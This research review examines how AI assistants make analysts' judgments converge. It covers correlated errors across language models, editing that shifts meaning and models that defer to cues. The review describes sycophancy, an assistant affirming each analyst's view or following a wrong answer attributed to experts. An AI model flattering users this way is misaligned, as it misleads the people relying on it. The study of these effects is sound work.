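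An assistant can provide only part of the benefit of hidden facts. It can find a neglected report in an archive, but it cannot supply what a border sentry saw if nobody wrote it down. If it gives every analyst the same summary, it also adds to the facts that everyone shares, which groups already discuss too much.

Authentic dissent is the hardest kind for an AI assistant to supply. Nemeth's dissenter was only text on a screen, so a written objection can clearly make people think. But her participants believed that a person had written the objection, meant it, and chosen to raise it. An analyst who types "argue against my draft" knows that none of this is true of the reply. Because she assigned the objection herself, she may come away surer of her draft if she reacts as Nemeth's participants did to assigned dissent. An objection that the assistant raises unprompted is less like an assignment,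 but she may still doubt that the assistant means it.

A machine's objection could also work better than a colleague's. It comes without the personal friction that Waddell and colleagues measured, and a commander can't threaten the assistant with punishment. Some analysts may find it easier to concede a point to software than to a colleague, while others may defer to the software when they should argue. Only trials with AI devil's advocates can show which reaction is more common.

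## Measurements of models: how alike their answers and errors are

An analyst who doubts her assistant's answer can ask it again or ask another company's model, but neither helps much if the second answer is wrong whenever the first is. Researchers have found that a model asked the same question repeatedly makes largely the same mistakes each time. Different models' mistakes overlap less, but still enough that asking two models is worth well under two independent opinions.

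### Similar wording, similar opinions, similar errors

Models can resemble one another in wording, in opinion or in error, with different effects on analysis.

| Models share | Example | Effect on analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Both call X's troop movements "a significant escalation" | Mostly harmless, though stock phrases can make drafts look more alike than their judgments are |
| An opinion | Both hold that a bluffer would not send blood to field hospitals | Saves argument if the opinion is sound, but hides an alternative if the evidence supports two readings |
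| An error | Both mistake last year's photograph of the border for this week's | Makes averages worse, and stops one model from catching the other's mistake |

Researchers can count shared errors only on questions with known answers, so most of the evidence on errors comes from exams and puzzles rather than open questions about what a foreign government will do.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measurement, covers wording and opinion together. It used 100 open-ended requests based on what people had typed into a chatbot, such as one for a motto for a self-help page. More than 70 models each answered every request 50 times, and the paper reports 25 of these models in detail. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar pairs of lists were, with 1 meaning identical.

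In 79 per cent of cases, one model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, so by this measure asking a different model produced an answer only slightly more distinct than asking the same model again. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto word for word. A DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model, from companies in different countries, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases.

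For scale, Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison makes 0.8 look more alarming than it is, because any two sensible answers to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all pairs in one of the original tests. Some convergence remains after this correction, but a high score alone doesn't show that two answers contain the same idea.

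Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. A river appeared in 80 per cent of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and in 90 per cent of answers from 43 of the original study's models. These rates are high, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team knows how often people would do so if given the same request. Schaeffer's team tried to find out with a small online survey, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

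Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compare models with people in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, using questions closer to an analyst's. They asked 500 people and 26 models for numerical judgments on 25 legal matters, such as how many weeks the police may track a suspect's car without a warrant. About half the people gave the reasonable number and the rest gave the ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers but varied less, even after the researchers had removed extreme answers from both groups. On some questions the models treated a flexible standard almost as a fixed rule. None of the questions has a correct answer, so this is a convergence of opinion, and the models' answers tended to favour governments and companies more than the human answers did.

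*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) found that raising the usual randomness setting hardly widened the range of opinions in a model's answers. The study tested seven models on 100 contested questions, used a language model to reduce each answer to the individual opinions it contained, and compared those opinions rather than the wording. An analyst who presses "regenerate" therefore shouldn't assume that a reworded answer offers a new view.

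### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025).

| Question set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
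| Leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared designs. The same held when 20 models rated how well applicants' CVs matched job descriptions and the researchers compared those ratings with their own. If this pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of them.

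Two features of exams probably exaggerate the effect. Question writers include wrong options meant to tempt people, so human candidates would also pick the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. Answer keys also contain mistakes. When a key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same error, and such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors than of a weak one's.

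Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible ranking would put near the bottom. But if 20 collection teams ranked their leads this way, they might all pass over an unusual lead even though they used many different models.

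*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports newer measurements of 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It also compares repeated answers from one model with answers from different models of similar accuracy, which is the choice the doubtful analyst faces. The table below applies the earlier formula for the effective number of analysts to figures from Chen's paper, Kohli (2026), and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026).

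| Where the second answer comes from | Error correlation | Two answers count as |
|---|---|---|
| The same model again (Chen) | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| A different model of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| Another of nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 1.4 |
| A model from the same family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| A model from a different family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 1.6 |

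The studies used different tests, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. Asking the same model again adds about a tenth of an independent opinion, while asking a different model adds about half. In practice, the benefit was modest. In Chen's main comparison, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best single model by about 2.7 percentage points. When the models differed in accuracy, voting usually did worse than using only the best of the three.

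In Kohli's panel, models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than models from different ones. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, at 0.60. Rewording the question or raising the randomness made almost no difference, but telling the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Kohli estimates that panels of people doing the same task contain roughly twice as many independent votes as the models. The estimate is rough because it comes from simulated panels and the answer key was itself the majority opinion of 100 people.

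Lower correlation also doesn't guarantee a better check. Suppose one model checks another's claims, and write p₁ and p₂ for the shares of false claims that each would accept. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

**p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

If a model and its checker each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors correlate at 0.36, 9.8 per cent of false claims get past both. Replacing the checker with an equally accurate one from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers that to 8.2 per cent. But if the new checker accepts 25 per cent of false claims, the figure is 9.5 per cent, which is almost no improvement for the agency.

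Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 openly available models. They used two kinds of simple classifier to look for signs in each model's internal activity that it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced shared acceptance of false claims from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one kind of classifier, but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with the other. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so an agency would do better to test the pair it plans to use than to rely on the models coming from different companies.

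Even a full table of correlations between pairs of models can't show how often all the models fail on the same question. Suppose three models each miss half the questions, and any two of them miss the same question a quarter of the time, as independent models would. All three could fail together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. Chen found that all 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 5 per cent, whereas a standard statistical model based on pairs predicted about 2 per cent. No method of voting or choosing among the models' answers could have got those 17 right.

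### Two readings of a Thai grading rule

The exam studies treat any departure from the answer key as an error, which makes little sense where competent people disagree about the right answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) examines such a case. In it, 26 models and three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council graded the same 15 exam answers, using the same questions, official solutions and grading rules.

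On 12 of the answers, the examiners agreed with one another about as well as the leading models did. In the other three, candidates reached the right conclusion about whether a company was bound by a contract but didn't cite the section of the law that decides this. The rules award 0 or 1 out of 10 for a right conclusion with unusable reasoning, and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning. They don't specify how to classify reasoning that leaves out the decisive section. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

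Twenty-two of the 26 models averaged 5 or more on the three answers, which put them in or near the majority's range. Three models fell between the two readings. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came close to the strict examiner, and even it gave one of the three answers 5.5. The majority reading prevailed among both large and small models, and both cheap and expensive ones. The three models that the researchers studied most closely all mentioned the missing section in their explanations, but gave it less weight than the strict examiner did.

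Suppose the Bar Council wants a single model to do the grading and picks the one that agrees best with its examiners. On one disputed answer, the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8. A strict model that gives 1 is off by 0, 6 and 7 points, an average of 4.3. A lenient model that gives 7 is off by 6, 0 and 1, an average of 2.3. If the two models do equally well on everything else, the lenient one is chosen, even though the strict one exactly matches a legitimate reading of the rule. Once the lenient model does all the grading, the strict reading held by a third of the examiners is no longer applied.

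Akarajaradwong and colleagues propose that this selection causes the asymmetry. It explains how an institution can lose a minority reading when it chooses a model, but it can't explain why 22 of the 26 models leaned towards the majority to begin with, since nobody had picked them for agreeing with these examiners.

The evidence is also thin, because it rests on three answers to one question, and three other examiners might have split two to one the other way. But even without the Thai result, an agency that tests assistants against a panel of senior analysts will favour whichever assistant shares the panel's majority view on whether a bluffer would send blood to field hospitals.

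### Groups of models agree too readily

An agency might try to restore disagreement by having several copies of a model argue with one another. Shao tested whether such groups behave like human groups by replaying 100 human discussions of the Wason card puzzle with model agents. Each agent started from the answer that one participant had given before the discussion.

About a fifth of the people never posted a message, which lowers the measured rate of human agreement. The fairest comparison therefore uses the 45 human groups in which everyone posted. Of these, 51 per cent ended in full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the matching agent groups in ordinary chat mode and 96 per cent in a mode that reasons at length before answering.

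Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic the same. In reasoning mode, 99 per cent of groups still reached full agreement, but 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Shao also tried hiding the agents' messages from one another. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87 to 31 per cent, so most of it had come from agents influencing each other. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100 to 91 per cent, because the agents usually reached the same answer separately even though they had started from different ones. Keeping copies of a model apart, as competitive analysis keeps teams apart, would therefore have preserved disagreement in chat mode but done little in reasoning mode.

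The main results come from two modes of one DeepSeek model, though a smaller model from another developer also agreed far more often than people did. These findings are a good reason not to use simulated teams to predict whether a dissenter on a real team would keep disagreeing.

### Why models resemble one another

One suspected cause is *overlapping training text*. Developers collect much of their text from the same parts of the web. If most published articles describe X's president as cautious, different companies' models trained on those articles will all tend to do the same. Developers may also train models on other models' output, which would increase the resemblance.

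This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tests it separately from other possible causes. Jiang and colleagues say the exact causes are unclear because developers keep training details private. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, share more errors. But models from one company share training text, methods and staff, and a statistical association can't show which of these is responsible. A proper test would require training several models that differ only in their training text.

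*Preference training*, the later stage that steers a model towards answers people rate highly, may narrow the answers further. Suppose a model names attack as the best explanation of X's movements in 60 answers out of 100 and bluff in the other 40, and raters slightly prefer attack because it is more familiar. If training multiplies the odds of attack by four, the split becomes 86 to 14. Raters at different companies who share this preference would push their models in the same direction.

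Researchers can test this more directly by comparing models with and without such training. Kim and colleagues describe work by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which models with preference training varied less across repeated answers. Yao also cites earlier findings that this kind of training narrows the range of opinions. This is fairly good evidence that preference training reduces variety within a model, but it doesn't show how much the training makes different companies' models more alike.

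The *format of the question* can hide differences between models. One model might give attack a probability of 60 per cent, while another might give attack 40 per cent and bluff and exercise 30 per cent each. An analyst who asks for the single most likely explanation, with the randomness turned down, will get "attack" from both.

Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without a list of possible answers. With the list, every question got a correct answer from at least one model. Without it, every model failed on ten of them. This is partly because models can guess correctly on multiple-choice tests. If 50 models guessed among four options, they would all miss less than once in a million questions. Removing the list also made the questions harder, and average accuracy fell from 66 to 51 per cent. The results suggest that multiple-choice tests understate how often every model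 fails on an open question, which is the kind analysts usually ask. The experiment did not measure similarity of opinion.

The last suspected cause, *sycophancy*, is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Preference training may encourage it, since people often like answers that agree with them. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested a related tendency, deference to others mentioned in the question. They gave four models yes-or-no questions and added that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given a particular answer, which was right only half the time. When the stated answer to a reading question was wrong, the models followed it 37 per cent of the time if it came from nine "experts" and 16 per cent if it came from nine other models. Without a hint, they were wrong on 10 to 12 per cent of the reading questions. Neither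 group gave reasons, so the difference between them comes from the label alone.

Unlike the other causes, sycophancy can keep users' views apart. Suppose a CIA analyst puts the chance of an attack at 70 per cent and her State Department colleague puts it at 30. An assistant that gave both of them an estimate of 50 would draw their views together, as happened with the analysts counting launchers. A sycophantic assistant would instead describe each analyst's estimate as well founded. The gap would stay at 40 points, so a measure of convergence would show no harm. But neither analyst would have heard the best argument against their own view, and both might arrive at the coordination meeting more confident in it.

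The effect reverses if analysts all bring the assistant the same opinion. An analyst who pastes in the agency's current line, with a note that its senior experts agree, gives the assistant the kind of cue that Bajaj and Tiganj's models followed even when it was wrong. If all her colleagues do the same, a deferential assistant will repeat the agency's view to each of them, and it will look like outside confirmation.

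## Experiments on people who consult a model

To find out whether an assistant is worth having, an agency would need to measure three things for the same group of people: how accurate each person is, how far apart their answers are, and how accurate their combined answer is. The assistant in the launcher example made each analyst more accurate but the average of their answers less accurate, so a trial that measures only individual accuracy can miss the harm. Many experiments now compare people with and without AI advice, but hardly any report all three measurements.

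### Forecasting with a careful assistant and a biased one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, came closest. In November 2023 they recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 991 who passed the checks each forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea that month and the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble.

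One group in the experiment got GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest models, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Another group got the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. The control group got a much weaker model that was told to give no forecasts. No group worked without AI, so the experiment compares advice that includes numbers with help that doesn't.

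Average errors were 24 per cent lower with the careful assistant than in the control group, and 28 per cent lower with the biased one. The second result is surprising because the biased assistant was a bad forecaster. When the researchers asked it the six questions directly, its answers were off by between 13 and 471 per cent, while the careful assistant's were off by between 4 and 55 per cent. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people think harder when they discuss numbers and uncertainty with a capable model. A simpler explanation is that someone who knows nothing about a subject can learn roughly how big the answer should be even from a poor estimate.

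One question fits the duller explanation well. It asked for the computing power of the bitcoin network, a figure in the hundreds of millions, and some participants seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The median forecast was about 100,000 times higher with the biased assistant than in the other groups, which brought it much closer to the truth. Without that question, the results look different:

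| Errors on the other five questions (lower is better) | Average individual error | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Careful assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The careful assistant reduced both the average individual error and the error of the group's median. The biased assistant cut the average individual error by 29 per cent but nearly doubled the median's error, as the theory of shared advice predicts when the advice is poor.

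That result is not secure enough to be a striking confirmation. The researchers dropped the bitcoin question only after seeing the results, and with it included, the biased assistant's group had the best median of the three. Their description of the calculation is also slightly ambiguous. They may have taken the median of people's errors instead of the error of the median forecast, in which case the last column shows the median individual's error, not the group's. They conclude that there was no consistent harm to group accuracy, which seems fair for six questions.

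They did not test whether the forecasts themselves converged, but people's errors varied less in both assisted groups than in the control group on all six questions. For the number of commercial flights in operation, the standard deviation of the errors was 90 per cent lower with the biased assistant. This suggests convergence but doesn't prove it, because a forecast that is 10 too high has the same error as one that is 10 too low.

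The assistants had no internet access, and a current model, three years newer, would give much better advice. By the earlier arithmetic, better advice makes the group more likely to gain. It probably also makes people defer more, including on questions where the model is wrong. Few trials have given forecasters a current model and measured the spread of their answers. One later experiment with executives found that a chatbot's advice did harm.

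### Three hundred executives and one share

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Some then consulted ChatGPT, and others talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

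The result on accuracy is weaker than the number of executives suggests. Suppose the share stood at $140, the peer groups forecast $138 on average and the ChatGPT users forecast $150. The peer groups would be more accurate if the share closed at $135, but the ChatGPT users would be more accurate if it closed at $155. The accuracy of every forecast depends on the same closing price, so the experiment in effect tested only once which kind of advice is more accurate. The experiment is much better evidence that ChatGPT made people more optimistic, because that doesn't depend on what the share did next. The headline results are about the level of people's forecasts and their confidence, and don't show whether the ChatGPT users' forecasts also moved closer together.

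Some evidence suggests the optimism wasn't a fluke. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models asked to forecast the short-term returns of individual shares predicted that trends would continue, although such returns tend to reverse. Their forecasts were too optimistic overall, and the ranges they gave were too narrow. A model with this tendency would push everyone who asked about a fast-rising share toward expecting further gains. A similar tendency might lead an assistant to predict that X's build-up will continue just because it has so far, though share prices are weak evidence for that.

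### Essays that end up in the middle

Analysts produce text as well as numbers. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI help affects the meaning of a text. The researchers asked 100 Americans, again recruited through Prolific, to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked.

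Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all, for example to look something up or get comments on a draft. Their essays resembled those of the people who had no AI. The other 27 let the model write much of the text. When software mapped the essays by meaning, theirs formed a tight cluster away from everyone else's. The share of essays that took no side was 69 per cent higher, in relative terms, among these heavy users than in the group without AI. If 30 in 100 people without AI had stayed neutral, about 51 in 100 heavy users would have.

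The participants chose how heavily to use the model, so the groups behind this figure weren't randomly assigned. People without a strong opinion about money and happiness may be more likely to write a neutral essay and more willing to let a machine write it. The fair comparison is between all 55 people who were offered the model and the 45 who weren't. If the light users were neutral as often as the people without AI, the increase across all 55 would be about 34 per cent. With so few people, that could easily be chance.

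The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else. An agency that asked its analysts whether they liked their assistant would probably not learn that it was changing what they argued.

Abdulhai and colleagues then avoided self-selection by having models edit existing essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students had each written an essay for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised it. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried five kinds of instruction, from revising generally to making minimal edits or correcting only grammar.

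The students' own revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly and in many different directions, while the models' revisions changed it much more, mostly in one direction, and moved the essays into a region of the map where no student's essay had been. Asking the models for minimal edits or only grammar corrections reduced the shift but did not remove it. For example, one student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, but added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

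The map of meanings may exaggerate the change, because the software that draws it responds to tone and vocabulary as well as argument, and the models made the essays much more formal. Even when told to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent. Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of reversed or softened conclusions but don't say how many of the 86 essays changed sides. The models had also received comments that asked for changes of content, which conflicts with an instruction to correct only the grammar. The comments can't be the main cause of the changes, though, because the models changed the essays even more without them.

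The instruction given to the model can also affect how much the results vary. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three different instructions. The variance in how the essays linked their points fell by 70 to 78 per cent, but the essays came to differ more in the range of perspectives they included. The depth of their arguments also became more varied when the instruction was specific enough. No student took part in the rewriting, so the study shows what an instruction can do to a text but not how people would use the tool.

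In an earlier experiment described by Inoshita and colleagues, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone or with one of two models. The essays became more alike when people used the model that had been through preference training, but not when they used the one that hadn't. This fits the suspicion that preference training narrows the range of a model's output.

### A dissent that passes through an AI editor

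Suppose the State Department's analyst writes, "We do not believe X will attack. A government that wanted us to see blood deliveries would arrange them exactly like this." She asks an AI assistant to correct the grammar. An edit of the kind Abdulhai and colleagues observed might read, "While the blood deliveries may be intended as a signal, the possibility of an attack remains significant."

Each change is defensible on its own, and the new version is more formal and sounds more balanced. But it is no longer a dissent, because an agency that expects war could sign it. It also drops the word "we", so readers can't tell that anyone holds the view. That may lead them to think less hard about the objection, since participants in Nemeth's experiments thought harder about an objection when they believed somebody meant it.

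The direction of such a change is hard to predict. The essays about money became more neutral, while those about self-driving cars tended to become more favourable to the technology. A dissenting paragraph might therefore become blander, or it might move closer to whatever view was familiar from the model's training.

Writing a probability as a number gives it some protection from careless editing. If the analyst had written "30 per cent" and an editor changed it to 50, anyone could spot the error, but "we do not believe" can become "remains significant" without anyone noticing. The reason for the dissent is more easily altered than the probability, and a minister would need that reason to decide to order another satellite pass.

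Abdulhai and colleagues studied how using AI affects peer reviewers' judgments. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning meeting, forbids reviewers to have AI write their reviews. A detection program nonetheless classed 21 per cent of the 75,000 reviews for its 2026 meeting as AI-generated. The researchers compared human and AI reviews of the same work, using about 9,000 papers that each had one review written entirely by a person and one written entirely by AI.

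The AI reviews had an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human reviews. The paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point, which doesn't match these averages. The human and AI reviewers also judged the papers by different criteria. People were 58 per cent more likely to name poor clarity as a weakness and 32 per cent more likely to comment on a paper's relevance. The AI reviewers were more than twice as likely to mention reproducibility and 84 per cent more likely to mention whether a method would work at a larger scale.

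This evidence is observational. Reviewers who break the rules may be lazier or more generous than the rest, and detection software makes mistakes. Still, a change in reviewers' criteria could matter more than a small rise in scores. If every supervisor checked drafts with the same assistant, they might all look for the same faults and neglect the same question, such as whether X could be bluffing.

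### Assistants that take a side

Jakesch and colleagues (2023) deliberately set up a writing assistant to consistently favour one side of a question, whereas the models that edited the student essays had no instructions to favour self-driving cars. They asked about 1,500 people online to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them the assistant, which suggested how to continue their sentences. The people who used it argued for its side more often than people who wrote alone, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had also moved towards that side.

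Williams-Ceci and colleagues have since found similar shifts on political questions such as the death penalty. Neither warning people about the assistant's bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards prevented the shift. This casts some doubt on Pfaff's recommendation that agencies train analysts to recognise AI's biases, although a brief warning to online volunteers is a much weaker measure than professional training.

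These experimenters measured average opinions rather than their spread, and they asked questions that have no correct answer. How their results bear on disagreement depends on who uses which assistant. If everyone uses the same one, its slant moves them all in the same direction. If two agencies used assistants with opposite slants, their analysts would disagree more, but the added disagreement would come from the assistants' suppliers, and a minister would learn nothing about Country X from it.

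### Reasons that stop people from checking

An assistant can also influence a decision after the writing is finished. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real proposals for improving access to health care. Seventy-two were experts, meaning they already worked with MIT Solve as staff, sponsors or reviewers, and the rest were community volunteers. They decided whether each proposal met a minimum standard, using both factual and subjective criteria.

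The screeners made some decisions without AI and others after seeing GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, either alone or with a written rationale. They were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they saw a recommendation, with or without a rationale. The rationales made no difference when the model's objection was factual. When the objection was a matter of opinion, screeners followed the model 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. Experts and volunteers reacted similarly.

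The researchers' conclusions about decision quality changed between versions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports that screeners with either kind of AI outperformed those without it. In the 2026 version, as De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Innovating with Generative AI*, only the bare recommendations improved decisions. In both versions, adding rationales to the recommendations made people more compliant but did not improve their decisions.

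The extra compliance consisted mostly of rejections. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that screeners who saw rationales turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should advance, and were less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. According to De Freitas and colleagues, these screeners spent less effort on the proposals themselves, and the effect was largest in borderline cases.

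The experiment treated the panel's verdict as the right answer, so it counted screeners as mistaken even when they had a good but unusual reason to disagree. It can't show how well people protected ideas that most experts disliked. It also didn't measure whether the screeners' decisions became more alike, though people who follow one model's verdicts on the same 48 proposals will tend to make similar decisions.

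A supervisor reviewing a draft makes a similar decision when she keeps or cuts the paragraph on bluffing. If the assistant recommends cutting it and adds that the argument is speculative and rests on one report, she has a ready justification and less reason to open the report. De Freitas and colleagues suggest withholding rationales in screening altogether. An intelligence agency can hardly do that, because its own standards require reasons for judgments. But Lane and colleagues tested rationales written to sound convincing, which differ from a link to the underlying intercept.

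Doctors may be vulnerable too. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and lay people judged medical images with AI advice. In some situations, adding an explanation did more harm than good.

### Professionals and volunteers

Expertise offers limited protection. In 2023 the consulting firm BCG gave GPT-4 to some of its consultants and compared them with colleagues without it. Those with the model did better on a creative task, but their ideas varied 41 per cent less. On a business problem where the model's answer was misleading, they did 23 per cent worse than the consultants without it. GPT-4 is old and a current model might solve that problem, but consultants could still trust a newer model when it gives a plausible wrong answer.

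Experiments with professionals provide evidence that people defer to wrong advice, that persuasive rationales increase compliance, and that ideas become more alike. The evidence that AI pushes writers towards neutrality or changes their opinions comes from online volunteers, as does the tentative evidence that biased advice can improve individuals' performance while making the group's worse. These volunteers had little at stake and often knew little about the subject. None of the experiments used intelligence analysts. An analyst who has followed a subject for ten years should be harder to persuade, although the experts at MIT Solve were no harder to persuade than the volunteers.

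Convergence did no visible harm in several of these cases. In the forecasting trial, the careful assistant made individuals more accurate, and apparently the group as well. People who used a model only to look things up or comment on their drafts wrote essays about as varied as those of people without one. On the bitcoin question, most of the disagreement that the assistant removed came from confusion about what the number meant, which ministers don't need to hear about.

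*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a randomised experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed ideas for new products, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI performed as well as pairs without it. Research staff leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards commercial ones when they worked without AI, but both groups produced more balanced proposals with it.

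For a company choosing a product, that is mostly good news. An intelligence agency might wrongly conclude from it that an assistant can replace the second analyst. In 2002, the Energy Department's centrifuge builders were useful because they applied their specialist knowledge to the aluminium tubes. A view that gave some weight to both sides would have been less accurate than theirs.

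## Observation of professions that already use language models

Forecasters, investors, financial analysts and scientists now use AI in their ordinary work, and much of what they produce is public. Researchers can therefore compare their judgments with what later happened, which outsiders can rarely do with an agency's judgments. But these professionals aren't randomly assigned to use AI, so each study relies on an accident or sudden change, such as a server failure or a regulator's order, to separate the effect of AI from other influences.

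### Forecasters on Metaculus

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro used the forecasting website Metaculus to test whether language models share forecasting errors and whether people have absorbed those errors. Volunteers on Metaculus assign probabilities to events, and the site combines their answers into a community forecast, a median that gives recent entries more weight.

Spiro first put 568 questions with known outcomes to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, so by the earlier formula the three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters. All three overstated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, but removing the 154 most suspect questions left the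 correlation at 0.78.

Spiro's correlation of 0.77 is far above the figure of about 0.4 that Chen and Kohli found between different models, probably partly because of how Spiro measured error. Suppose every event on a list has a 30 per cent chance of happening, and two forecasters each flip a coin to choose between forecasts of 10 and 50 per cent. Their forecasts are independent, yet their errors correlate at 0.84, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but the human range comes from earlier research on crowds, and Metaculus forecasters' errors might be much more strongly correlated on these same questions. Other tests show that models share errors, but Spiro's test can't show how much.

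The second study looked for the models' influence on people. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while 179 of the questions were open. For each one, Spiro took the last community forecast before November and the first after 1 February 2023, and checked whether it had moved towards the models' answer. On average it had, with a correlation of 0.20. But the models gave their answers in 2025, when they may have known more about the outcome, and people also tend to get closer to the truth as news arrives. Both could have been heading for the same place separately. A regression, which estimates several influences at once, can separate the two:

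**change in community forecast = a + b × (outcome − old forecast) + c × (models' forecast − old forecast)**

Here b measures movement towards the truth, and c measures any further pull towards the models. Spiro estimated b at 0.061 and c at 0.023. Suppose the community's old forecast was 40 per cent, the models' forecast was 60 per cent, and the event happened. The outcome was 60 points above the old forecast, which accounts for a rise of 3.7 points. The models' forecast was 20 points above it, which accounts for about half a point more.

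The half-point estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95 per cent confidence interval for c runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so in this example the models could have moved the Metaculus median anywhere from half a point down to one and a half points up. If the true value of c were 0.023, a study of this size would detect it only 23 per cent of the time, and Spiro estimates that a reasonable chance would require about 500 questions. The result does rule out a large effect. The analysts counting missile launchers moved halfway towards their assistant's answer, which would be a c of 0.5, far above the upper end of the interval.

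It would have been surprising if the Metaculus median had shifted toward the models' errors. By February 2023 ChatGPT was nine weeks old, and the models whose influence Spiro measured did not yet exist. Metaculus forecasters are also an elite group with little reason to defer to the models. Their community forecast had a Brier score of 0.084 on the full set of questions, against 0.161 for the best of the three models (lower is better). A median also barely moves if a minority copies a chatbot, and it can stay the same while everyone's forecasts move closer to it. The study therefore tests whether people picked up the models' errors, but it provides almost no evidence about whether their forecasts converged.

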